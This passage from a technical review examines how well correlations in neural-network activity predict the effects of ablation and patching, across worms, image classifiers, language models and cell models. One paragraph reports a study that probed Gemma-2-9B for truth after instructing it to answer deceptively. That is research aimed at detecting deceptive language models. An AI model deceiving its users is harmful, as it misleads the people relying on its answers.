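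Randi and colleagues also recorded worms without stimulation and calculated the correlations in their spontaneous activity. Synapse counts predicted these correlations poorly, the simulation based on wiring did better, and a simulation based on the measured responses did best. That last simulation matched most closely when they drove only six neurons and let the activity spread. They chose the six that gave the best match, so the agreement is somewhat inflated. Still, the result illustrates common input well, because a few sources were enough to reproduce much of the pattern of correlations across the head.

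This comparison uses measured influence to predict correlations, but a researcher tracing circuits needs to infer influence from correlations. The predictions can be good even if many correlated neurons do not influence each other.

### Recovering a circuit built by hand

Researchers can design small artificial networks so that the correct circuits are known in advance. In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) built networks that sort points on a plane into four quadrants. In one of them, four first-layer units detect positive x, negative x, positive y and negative y, respectively. Four second-layer units combine these signals. For example, one responds when x and y are both positive.

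Bleher represents the relations among units as a directed simplicial complex, a graph that can also contain triangles and larger groups. An edge from A to B means that suppressing A changes B. A triangle means that suppressing two units together changes a third.

The method suppresses a unit by changing the input step by step, by as little as possible, until the unit switches off, and recalculates the whole network at each step. Setting the unit to zero directly could produce a combination of activations that no input would cause. Another unit counts as affected if its activation changes reliably over 128 inputs.

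For example, at the point (2, 1), the detectors for positive x and positive y have activations of 2 and 1, and the quadrant unit adds them to get 3. Directly setting the quadrant unit to zero would leave both detectors unchanged. Bleher's method instead moves the point down and to the left until the quadrant unit switches off, at about (0.61, −0.49). By then the detectors have fallen to 0.61 and 0.

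The method's main advantage is that the network can reach every state along this path. These states may not be typical, however. In an image classifier, the smallest change to the pixels that switches off a unit might look like faint noise rather than anything in a real photograph.

The method recovered the designed pathways. In each quadrant, the edges that appeared after the least suppression joined the quadrant unit to its two detectors. Bleher also checked whether four versions of circuit-discovery methods, which score connections by patching or gradients, kept the edges that follow real connections. In 26 of 32 comparisons, the circuit-discovery method kept all of these edges.

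But only four of the ten edges in each quadrant follow a real connection. Four run backwards from the second layer to the first, and two join units in the same layer. These six edges arise because the method changes the input, which changes every unit that depends on it. Bleher takes the backward edges to show that the quadrant unit cannot switch off unless its detectors' activity also falls. That is true when only the input changes, but it describes which units vary together, not which unit affects which.

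Using layer order would remove these six edges, but the same error would remain between earlier and later units. Changing a photograph to suppress a window unit might well remove some wheel signal too, so the activation of a later unit that only copies the wheel unit would also fall. Ablations that change the input are therefore closer to functional connectivity than their causal description suggests.

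The method also missed the combination that defines a quadrant. It tests a group of units only if all the smaller groups within it have already passed. The detectors for positive x and positive y don't affect each other, so the method never tested them together. As a result, the complex shows two separate edges where the design has an AND gate. Even a triangle would not prove that two units act in combination, because the test doesn't compare their joint effect with their separate effects.

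### Comparing with random weights

Bleher also trained networks on the same task. Their complexes contained larger groups of units and more parts in total, with 24 to 365 units, edges and larger groups, compared with 13 to 23 in the handcrafted networks. This might mean that training had spread the computation over many units working together.

To test this, Bleher analysed networks of the same shape with random weights, which classified points no better than chance. The table gives the number of parts for the design with four units per hidden layer.

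| Quadrant | Trained | Random 1 | Random 2 | Random 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y positive | 24 | 48 | 100 | 10 |
| x negative, y positive | 220 | 370 | 419 | 8 |
| x and y negative | 132 | 62 | 38 | 20 |
| x positive, y negative | 38 | 10 | 27 | 58 |

In five of the twelve comparisons, the random network's complex was larger than the trained network's. In a narrower design, all twelve random complexes were smaller than the trained ones for the same quadrant, although one was close, with 327 parts to 346. Bleher concludes that the size of a complex does not show that training produced its structure.

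Random networks have this much structure partly because all their units depend on the same inputs. If two units are random weighted sums of d independent inputs with equal variance, the typical size of their correlation (its root mean square) is 1/√d. For the two coordinates in Bleher's task, that is 0.71 before any training. For 100 independent inputs, it is 0.1. The problem should therefore be smaller in larger networks, but by less than the number of pixels alone would imply, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent.

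Comparing a trained network with a randomly weighted one tests whether a measure detects learning, but doesn't test whether it detects causation. The units in a random network are connected, and silencing them has effects that a good influence measure should find. A measure that gives similar results before and after training may therefore describe the connections correctly, but it isn't detecting anything the network learned. A measure can also pass this control and still confuse common input with influence. The GPT-2 head-role test, for example, passed without showing that the heads in a community affect one another.

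The choice of control also matters. For one quadrant, Bleher's three random networks gave 370, 419 and 8 parts, so a researcher who tried only one could have reached either conclusion. Bleher also gave the trained and random networks the same inputs, so that only the weights differed. Training usually changes both the sizes of the weights and their arrangement. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer would keep their sizes and test the arrangement alone.

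### Applying these tests to trained networks

Artificial networks avoid the variability that biologists face. Responses to the same stimulation varied in size, timing and even sign between worms and within one worm over time, and the researchers measured some pairs of neurons up to 59 times. A trained network normally gives the same result every time, so one run is enough to establish an effect on a given input. Researchers still need many inputs to learn how general the effect is.

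The worm's wiring diagram also omits the paths that some chemical signals take. A deep network's weights include every path, so any mismatch between weights and measured influence must come from the inputs or from how a researcher combines the weights. An analysis can still leave paths out, as Li and colleagues' graph of attention heads does with those through the MLP layers.

Stimulating a neuron in a worm measures its influence on other neurons through all paths at once. In a deep network, researchers can hold the intermediate units fixed to measure the direct effect alone. They can also test pairs of units together, which would reveal the AND gate that Bleher's method missed.

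Methods that rely on time are harder to transfer. When a feedforward network classifies a photograph, each unit produces a single activation or map, so there is no time series for Granger causality or CITS to analyze. Layer order already provides the direction that these methods try to infer. In a language model, attention carries information from earlier words to later ones, so a researcher could apply a lagged method across a text. But the method would treat everything that passes between layers at one word as simultaneous, including much of what a circuit computes.

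The handcrafted networks have only seven or eight hidden units, and the number of groups to test grows so quickly that Bleher's method is limited to small networks. Success at that scale is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a model with millions of units, though failure is a good reason for caution. No one designed the circuits in a large trained network, so researchers have to intervene on its units to establish the correct answers for testing a method.

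## Correlation and intervention compared in the same network

Several studies have computed a statistic from a network's activity and then intervened on the same units, so we can count how often the two agree. The earliest studies measured how strongly each unit's activity depended on the class of the image, rather than how units correlated with each other. They then checked whether the network relied on the units that carried the most information about a class.

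### Class selectivity in image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, gave each unit a selectivity score:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1. They then set units to zero one at a time and measured how the loss on test images changed.

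In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network for the CIFAR-10 photographs it was −0.428, so ablating the more selective units tended to do less damage. Mutual information, which can also be high for units that carry information about several classes, did not predict damage any better.

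The negative figure partly reflects depth. Selectivity rises with depth, while ablating units does more damage in early layers, so pooling the layers would produce a negative correlation even if there were none within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues examined each layer separately, the negative relation came mostly from early layers, and later layers showed none. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) also warns against pooling, because first-layer units extract general features that the second layer combines into class-specific ones. The general units score low on selectivity, but removing them deprives the second layer of its inputs.

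Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that a selective unit's effect is hard to see in overall accuracy. They studied a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Averaged over all 365 classes, those two drops together amount to 0.1 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

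The more selective a unit was, the more accuracy fell in its worst-hit class when the unit was removed. Zhou and colleagues also correlated each unit's activation with the network's predicted probability for each class, which is functional connectivity between a unit and an output. They trained a simple classifier on these correlations in three copies of the network and used it to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when each unit in two other copies was removed. The classifier was right for 38% of units, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing among 365 classes. Correlation therefore predicted a unit's effect much better than chance but was still wrong for most units. The test may understate how well correlation predicts these effects, because with 200 test images per class, chance partly determines which class is hit worst.

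Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, objected to ablation as a method. Removing one unit may have little effect if others carry the same information. It also shows only how a trained network performs without that unit, not whether the network needed selective units to begin with. They therefore trained networks with a penalty on selectivity. On CIFAR-10, they cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no drop in accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a 2% drop. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by over 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy on both datasets. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later reported that selectivity does matter for learning in the first epochs (passes through the training data).

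A network can evidently classify images without selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. Circuit tracing concerns ordinary networks, so the class-by-class results are more relevant to it. They suggest that a unit's statistics often predict its effects if the researcher looks at the right output.

### Selective units in language models

Researchers have made the same argument about language models. *CRANE* (2026) objects that studies of multilingual models often assume, without testing, that neurons active mainly for one language are important for that language. When other researchers tested selective units, the units usually had the expected effect, but it was often small.

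*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) studied neurons that distinguish two senses of a word such as "match". In models of up to 345 million parameters, ablating these neurons changed the model's predictions three to five times as much as ablating matched control neurons. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1. The effects were also specific to word sense. In GPT-2, ablating the neurons for one sense raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences using that sense and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences using the other.

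*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) found sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 that respond to particular names when the name is the correct next word. Ablating one of them reduced the model's preference for the correct name by an average of 0.67 logits, from a baseline of 3.71, and had almost no effect on prompts with other names. Ablating fifteen at once still left 98% of answers correct. The paper takes this as evidence that the features contribute to the answer but aren't necessary for it. But if the fifteen features respond to different names, only about one of them matters for each prompt, so ablating all fifteen is hardly a stronger test than ablating one.

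### Ranking the same neurons twice

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, compared a correlational ranking directly with a causal one. Their prompts contain a record with a website's domain name and IP address, followed by a question that asks for one of the two. In each of five language models, they used ablation and activation patching to find between one and nine attention heads that help to retrieve the answer. They then ranked the "neurons" in those heads, by which they mean single dimensions of a head's output, in two ways:

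- **Ablation.** They set the neuron to zero at every token and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct answer's first token.
- **Information gain.** They sorted the neuron's activations at the last token into eight equally filled bins. They then calculated how much knowing the bin reduces uncertainty about whether the prompt asks for network information or for the answer to a sum.

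The top neuron in each ranking, given as layer, head and dimension, was as follows.

| Model | Heads searched | Top by ablation | Top by information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 9 | 15, 1, 0 | 15, 1, 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 29, 12, 82 | 29, 12, 27 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | 23, 15, 8 | 19, 4, 1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5 | 32, 2, 141 | 32, 2, 7 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 2 | 30, 0, 183 | 30, 0, 48 |

The rankings had the same top neuron in one of five models. In three others, the top neurons were different but in the same head. This is weak evidence of agreement because Qwen3-8B had only one candidate head and Gemma-4-E2B had two.

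Comparing only the top-ranked neurons is a strict test, since two rankings can be very similar overall and still differ at the top. Ties make such a difference more likely. Information gain between two equally common kinds of prompt cannot exceed one bit, and a question about a web record is easy to tell from a sum, so several neurons could reach that maximum. The choice among them would then be arbitrary. A rank correlation over all the neurons would have been more informative.

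Correlation and ablation also measure different things here, since a neuron can distinguish web questions from sums without helping to copy the right address. A fairer comparison with ablation would have been to correlate each neuron's activation with the log-probability of the correct answer, using only retrieval prompts.

The neuron that mattered most in Qwen3-8B carried little information by itself. As a detector of retrieval prompts, it had an AUC of 0.665 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), compared with an average of 0.633 for random neurons in the same head and 1.000 for the whole head. In Qwen3.5-9B, the neuron with the largest ablation effect scored 1.000 on the original data but 0.285 on internet records from another source, mixed with trivia questions. The relation between the neuron's activity and the label had reversed, which shows how much a statistic can depend on the input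 distribution.

### Features matched by direction

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tests features in a small artificial network where the correct answer is known. The network compresses 32 input features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained sparse autoencoders on this network, each with 128 directions, and matched each of the 22 features to the most similar direction. By a common standard, a feature counts as recovered if the absolute cosine similarity is at least 0.90.

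For each match, Bal presented inputs containing only that feature and set the matched direction's activation to zero. Causal specificity is the resulting fall in the feature's own output divided by the average change in the other features' outputs. The median was 169 with a good autoencoder and zero with a deliberately poor one. The poor one's median was zero because, for 17 of the 22 features, the matched direction was never active when the feature was present, so setting it to zero changed nothing.

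Bal's abstract states that up to 77% of features passing the 0.90 bar were causally inert. That figure is 17 out of all 22 matches, and only one of the 17 passed the bar. Bal then repeated the audit with stricter control over the computation:

| Autoencoder | Passed the bar | Passed but inert |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 22 of 22 | 2 (9%) |
| Poor | 18 of 22 | 3 (17%) |

The poor autoencoder recovered only about 11% of features in the original experiments, so its results vary greatly between training runs.

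The two inert matches in the good autoencoder occur because the network stores some pairs of features as opposite directions along one axis. The autoencoder learned a single direction for each such pair, and this direction is active for only one of the two features. Its cosine similarity with the other feature is close to −1, which counts as a near-perfect match when the sign is dropped. Keeping the sign would have excluded both matches.

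Bal calls this kind of matching correlational, but it compares directions and uses no recorded activity. Recorded activity exposed the failures, since ablating a direction that is never active cannot have an effect. The audit is therefore a good argument against relying on geometry alone, but it has little bearing on functional connectivity. Bal also examined a published autoencoder for GPT-2 and found that one of seven matches was inert, but seven matches are too few to estimate a rate.

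### A 91–95% overlap that chance explains

Kendiukhov's study of cell models contains what looks like the strongest agreement between correlation and intervention. The model, Geneformer, processes a list of the genes active in a cell. Kendiukhov ablated 120 sparse autoencoder features, 30 in each of four layers, and recorded which later features changed. In earlier work, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, he had linked features in different layers by pointwise mutual information:

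PMI(i, j) = log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j))]

P(i) is the share of positions at which feature i is active, and P(i, j) is the share at which both features are active. The earlier work counted a PMI above 3 as a strong link, meaning the two features are active together more than eight times as often as they would be if independent.

Between 91% and 95% of the features that responded to ablation were also targets of co-activation links between the same two layers. Kendiukhov concludes that this validates both methods. But co-activation had marked nearly all of the 4,608 features in each layer's autoencoder as targets, so even a random set of features would overlap heavily with them.

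| Layers | Co-activation targets | Share of all 4,608 | Share of live features | Reported overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 4,101 | 89.0% | 89.6% | 90.6% |
| 5 to 11 | 4,369 | 94.8% | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| 11 to 17 | 4,205 | 91.3% | 91.8% | 91.7% |

Live features, meaning those that are ever active, are the better basis for comparison because neither method can target a dead feature. The reported overlap is one point above that baseline in the first row and slightly below it in the other two. The overlap between random sets of the same size would typically vary by 0.6 to 0.8 points, so the reported overlap is about what chance would give.

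The two analyses also had no source features in common, so even an overlap well above chance would not have shown that the two methods had found the same links. A match required only a shared target. For example, an ablation link from feature A to feature C and a co-activation link from feature B to feature C would count as a match because both end at C.

A valid test would use the same source features for both methods. For each source and target, the researcher would record the PMI and how much the target changes when the source is ablated. After matching pairs for how often each feature is active, the researcher would measure how much more often ablation has an effect in strongly co-active pairs than in the rest.

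Most of the data for this test may already exist. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) ablated 4,065 features in layer 5 and recorded the effects in layers 6, 11 and 17, and the co-activation graph covers layers 5 and 11. Each ablated feature affected an average of 343 later features, about 2.5% of the live ones. Co-activation would be a useful guide to causal links if 10% of strongly co-active pairs showed an effect, but not if only 2.5% did, since that is the rate expected for pairs chosen at random.

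The test should also use the size of each change. Kendiukhov counts a link when the average change is large relative to the spread of changes across cells, so a tiny change that is nearly identical in every cell can qualify as a strong link.

### Five kinds of disagreement

Some disagreements come from a poor comparison, like Kendiukhov's overlap or the ties in information gain. Others would remain even in a perfect comparison, because activity and influence are different things. They fall into five kinds, which need different checks.

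| Kind | Correlation | Effect of ablating the earlier unit | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept carried but not used | High | Little or none on the model's output | Ablate and measure the output |
| Common input | High | None on the correlated unit | Ablate and record the later unit |
| Redundancy | High | Small | Ablate the duplicates together |
| Inhibition | Negative, or hidden by a shared concept | The later unit rises | Include inputs on which the later unit is off |
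| Rare activity | Near zero over all inputs | Large on a few inputs | Use inputs on which the earlier unit is active |

A linear probe can read a concept from features that have little effect on the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads from Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's activations whether a statement is true. They instructed the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively, then ablated sparse autoencoder features and counted how many answers changed. Ablating 16 features that ranked high both for the probe and for the gradient of the model's answer changed 13% of answers, and ablating 54 changed 27%. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. The probe-only features did shift the probe's own reading much more.

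Some features therefore carry information about truth that the model barely uses for this answer. The gap is smaller, at 12.2% against 8.5%, when the researchers choose features on one half of the statements and test them on the other. The probe's features still had several times the effect of random ones, so the model does make some use of them.

The best measured case of **common input** is still the attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that share weights, which correlate strongly although they cannot affect one another at the same token. A concept that is carried but not used often involves common input too, since the unit and the output can both depend on the same property of the text. Unlike a unit that carries an unused concept, a unit with common input may be important elsewhere in the network, even though it does not drive the unit it correlates with.

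In *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, the effect of removing a single unit was only weakly related to its selectivity, as Morcos and colleagues had also found. According to Leavitt and Morcos, removing many units in order of selectivity suggested that selective units do help. They attribute the difference between the two results to units that duplicate one another.

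A small effect from a single ablation may reflect measurement error rather than redundancy. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) zeroed individual neurons in a language model with 250,880 of them. The median effect was 0.000024, well below the 0.0001 that rounding error alone can produce. In each of 50 groups of 100 neurons, the individual effects added up to a negative number, but ablating the whole group had a positive effect in 90% of the groups. At that scale, a single neuron's measured effect is too unreliable to confirm or contradict a correlation.

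In about 20% of Kendiukhov's links in Geneformer, ablating the earlier feature makes the later one more active, which suggests that the earlier feature inhibits it. In scGPT, a second cell model, the share is 34.5%. (Kendiukhov applies the word "inhibitory" to the other links, where ablation makes the later feature less active, but those are excitatory.) A search for features that are often active together will tend to miss inhibition. The true share of inhibitory links may be lower than these figures, because the autoencoders keep only the 32 strongest features at each position. When ablation pushes one feature out of the top 32, another takes its place even if nothing had been inhibiting it.

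After seeing their overall results, Guo and colleagues selected an example from Gemma-2-9B with a prompt about the language people speak in Turkey. Ablating the feature that an activity-based score ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the feature ranked 23rd altered the activations only a quarter as much but raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403, so this feature had been suppressing the correct answer.

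Two units that detect the same rare concept can have a correlation close to zero. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) suggests that this matters in practice. In three of the four types of sparse autoencoder it examined, features that were active less often were more likely to be causally important (rank correlations between −0.10 and −0.70). The fourth type, which keeps a fixed number of features at each token, showed the opposite relation (+0.74). The paper attributes this exception to a link in that design between how often and how strongly a feature is active, which affects the gradient-based estimate of the feature's importance. The paper did not correlate features with one another, so it gives a reason to expect that correlation misses connections but does not measure how many.

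### What correlation is still good for

Measuring correlations takes much less compute than intervening. Ablating 120 features in 200 cells took Kendiukhov 24,776 passes through Geneformer and 7.5 hours. At the same rate, ablating all 82,525 live features would take about seven months. The co-activation graph between layers used 500,000 recorded positions, roughly the number in 250 cells, and one set of recordings covers every pair of features. The exhaustive study of layer 5 reduced the compute by using 20 cells per feature instead of 200, which leaves less evidence about how general each effect is.

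Measuring the correlation between two units also doesn't require choosing an output, whereas a gradient needs a target and the ablations of Kadir and colleagues needed a task with a known correct answer. A researcher who doesn't yet know what a network uses a concept for can still record which units vary with it. For example, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) matched neurons in Pythia-160M with counterparts in GPT-2 without using any task. Zeroing the 2,672 matched neurons, about 7% of the total, raised perplexity sharply, and much more than zeroing the same number of unmatched neurons from the same layers.

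Measuring activity can also help choose which features or neurons to test. Ablating 16 features that Tiwari and colleagues chose by geometry alone changed 6.1% of answers, compared with 17.6% when they also considered how active each feature was. Ablating hub neurons likewise did more damage than ablating random ones, as did ablating the units most active on CatFish images, although attribution found better units for CatFish.

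These comparisons show that selecting units by their activity can raise the share of candidates that matter, but they don't show how many important units this method misses. To estimate that, researchers would also have to ablate a random sample of low-scoring units. The test inputs should include some that activate rare features, and researchers should count both increases and decreases in later units' activity, because correlation is most likely to rank inhibitory and rarely active units near the bottom.

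## When interventions mislead

Ablation and patching have so far served as the standard for judging correlation. But they can miss a unit that matters, or produce an effect that never occurs in the intact network. Their results can also change with the replacement value, the inputs and the output measured.

### Choosing the replacement value

Zeroing a unit removes its signal only if zero is a neutral value for that unit. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied this with pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single fact. If a unit's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with a midpoint of m, they assign any replacement value v a dose:

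λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 replaces the unit's activation with its activation on the other statement. Suppose a unit has activation 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, and averages 1.5 over the whole dataset.

| Replacement | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
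| Zero | −2 | 2 |
| Dataset average | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Partner's activation | −1 | −1 |

On the false statement, zeroing doubles the signal it was meant to remove. In four language models, Ahmad and colleagues found that later units responded almost linearly to doses between −1 and 1 but levelled off below −1, so the effect of an ablation outside this range is a poor guide to what the unit normally does.

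Zeroing a component can also change how strongly the rest of the network affects the output. Before a transformer computes its output, it divides the residual stream by a scale proportional to the stream's length. Removing a component usually shortens the stream, so dividing by the smaller scale amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the resulting change in the correct token's logit for a component with nothing after it but this division:

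change = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × D

S and S′ are the scales before and after the ablation, and D is the change in the component's own contribution. Suppose the logit is 15 and ablation removes a contribution of 0.5. If S/S′ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.21. If S/S′ is 1.05, the logit rises by 0.225, even though the component supported the correct answer.

Rushing and Nanda measured the scale for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the correct answer. The scale fell on every token when they zeroed the head's output, on 98.75% when they replaced it with the head's average output, and on 90.66% when they replaced it with the head's output on unrelated text. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the correct answer's logit even where that head had been supporting it.

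The usual remedy is to replace the unit's activation with one from a real input. That value is realistic on its own, but there may be no input that produces it together with the rest of the network's activations. Bleher's method of changing the input avoids such combinations but also changes other units.

### Self-repair and redundancy

When researchers ablate a component, later layers can make up for much of the loss, so even an important component may show only a small effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model using 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer added to the logit of the model's original answer.

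When McGrath and colleagues ablated a layer of a language model, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more to the output token's logit than before, and late MLP layers, which often lower that logit, lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit. Earlier researchers had suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that switches units off at random, but the developers of this model had not used it.

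Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after ablating single attention heads on ordinary text. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution. They estimated that the change in scale might explain 30% of the self-repair and doubted that the rest had a single explanation.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that there is one. In their account, some later units are counterweights, which already oppose an earlier unit in the intact model. Removing the earlier unit's signal also removes the opposition, which looks like compensation. They measure a later unit's contribution E by how much patching it reduces the model's preference for the correct verdict, and they model E as a straight line:

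E = own + γλ

Here λ is the dose applied to the earlier unit, and "own" is the part of the later unit's contribution that does not depend on λ. A counterweight has a negative γ. If "own" is 0 and γ is −2, the later unit lowers the preference by 2 in the intact model and has no effect when λ is 0. A researcher who compared only these two states would see a gain of 2 and might conclude that the later unit had started to compensate.

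Of 81 later neurons and directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted contributions at two others, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. However, many smooth responses look nearly straight over such a short range. The researchers had also selected neurons and directions that promote or suppress words related to truth. In the GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences with a name, they found seven counterweights among the attention heads. Counterweights are probably common in these two tasks, but these results are weak evidence that they explain self-repair in general.

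The GPT-2 circuit also shows how large the error can be. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating the circuit's three main name-copying heads changes the logit margin between the right and wrong names by only 0.28, compared with an original margin of 2.57. Ablating these heads together with eight known backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

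Gong and colleagues look for backups by measuring each remaining head's effect twice, once with the main heads intact and once with them ablated, and ranking the heads by the increase. The ranking had an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score computed on the intact model. But only eight of the 141 candidates were backups, and the average precision was 0.557, so the top of the ranking still included many other heads. Researchers must also know the main heads in advance. When Gong and colleagues started from other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC averaged 0.40, below chance.

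*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* also ablated features together in Geneformer, using eight groups of three features, seven of them drawn from a single biological process. On average, the joint effect was 74% of the sum of the individual effects for pairs and 59% for triples. Of 5,000 joint effects of triples, 94.1% were smaller than the sum and 0.14% were larger. The paper concludes that the features are highly redundant and that the model has no units that need several of them at once.

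If two features back each other up, so that either one is enough, ablating one would do nothing and ablating both would do all the damage. The joint effect would then exceed the sum of the individual effects, as it does in GPT-2. An AND gate would produce a joint effect below the sum, because ablating either input already switches it off.

The ratios may also come from how the study measures effects. For single features, it divides the average change by the spread of changes across cells. If two features have equal and independent effects, ablating both doubles the average change but multiplies the spread by only √2. The joint effect would then be 1/√2, or 0.71, of the sum of the single effects for pairs, and 1/√3, or 0.58, for triples. These are close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59, so if the study used the same measure for groups, its result could arise without redundancy. Comparing the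 average changes without dividing by the spread would test this.

### Pathways that the network does not use

Patching a direction can change the output through a pathway that is inactive on every real input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

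output = 2h₂ + h₃

The signal travels through h₃. The activation of h₁ varies with the input but does not affect the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is always 0. Suppose a researcher runs the network on an input of 1 and patches the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ with its value from an input of 5. The two values differ only because of h₁, but the patch spreads the difference over both units and changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output, 2h₂ + h₃, rises from 1 to 5, as it would if the researcher had patched h₃. The direction appears to carry the signal only because the patch gives h₂ a value it never otherwise has.

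Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. They used distributed alignment search to train a direction so that patching it would make the model respond as if the two names had appeared in the opposite order. The scores below show how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A score above 100% means the patched model preferred the wrong name on average.

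| What they patched | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The complete state | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The disconnected part of the direction is the part that doesn't pass through later weights, so removing it should make little difference if the network uses the direction. Removing it eliminated most of the effect in the MLP layer but preserved most of it in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider the direction faithful to the model's computation.

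Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test would also reject h₃, even though the small network uses it. Removing the disconnected part of h₃'s direction (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and their patch along this vector produces an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

But Wu and colleagues keep the shortened vector at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues describe patching the full direction it points in. Patching the full direction gives an output of 5, so h₃ passes. The misleading direction then passes too, because the network has only one output and both directions leave the same remainder. We therefore cannot tell from the small network whether the test works. The test should be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP layer writes to 768 dimensions.

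Wu and colleagues point out that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues argue that removing half of the preference is still significant because several components often share a signal.

The two groups also disagree about what counts as an illusion. Wu and colleagues are right that such pathways are real features of the network, but a circuit is meant to explain the network's behavior on real inputs, and h₂ does not contribute to that behavior.

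Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose comparing the effect of every learned direction with the effect of patching the complete state at the same place. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction.

In six small language models, intervening on learned directions had significantly larger effects than intervening on the complete state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. Most of the excess came from training objectives that reward larger effects. Just before the output, directions trained with the standard objective typically had 1.64 to 3.00 times the effect of replacing the whole input, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole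 input, they typically missed it by only 3%. By this standard, even the residual stream direction in GPT-2 has a somewhat inflated effect, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the complete state.

### Several circuits for one task

A search that uses realistic replacement values can still return different circuits for the same task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with sequences that contain five tokens, a target, ten other tokens, and then the first five again. The model should predict the target next.

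The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency ranges in the training data, plus a control mixture. For each of these five conditions, they searched for a circuit three times in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The search patches connections one at a time and discards those with little effect. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity between pairs of circuits.

| Model size (parameters) | Same condition | Different conditions |
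|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 |

In the largest model, two circuits of equal size from the same condition would share only about 56% of their connections. Changing token frequency reduced the overlap only slightly below that.

The circuits nevertheless appeared to do the same thing. Connections found in only one condition improved accuracy in the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as in their own. Connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The researchers checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow two rules that used different components. The tests distinguished the two. But the study could have missed very small differences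 in the Pythia models, or specialisation inside a component.

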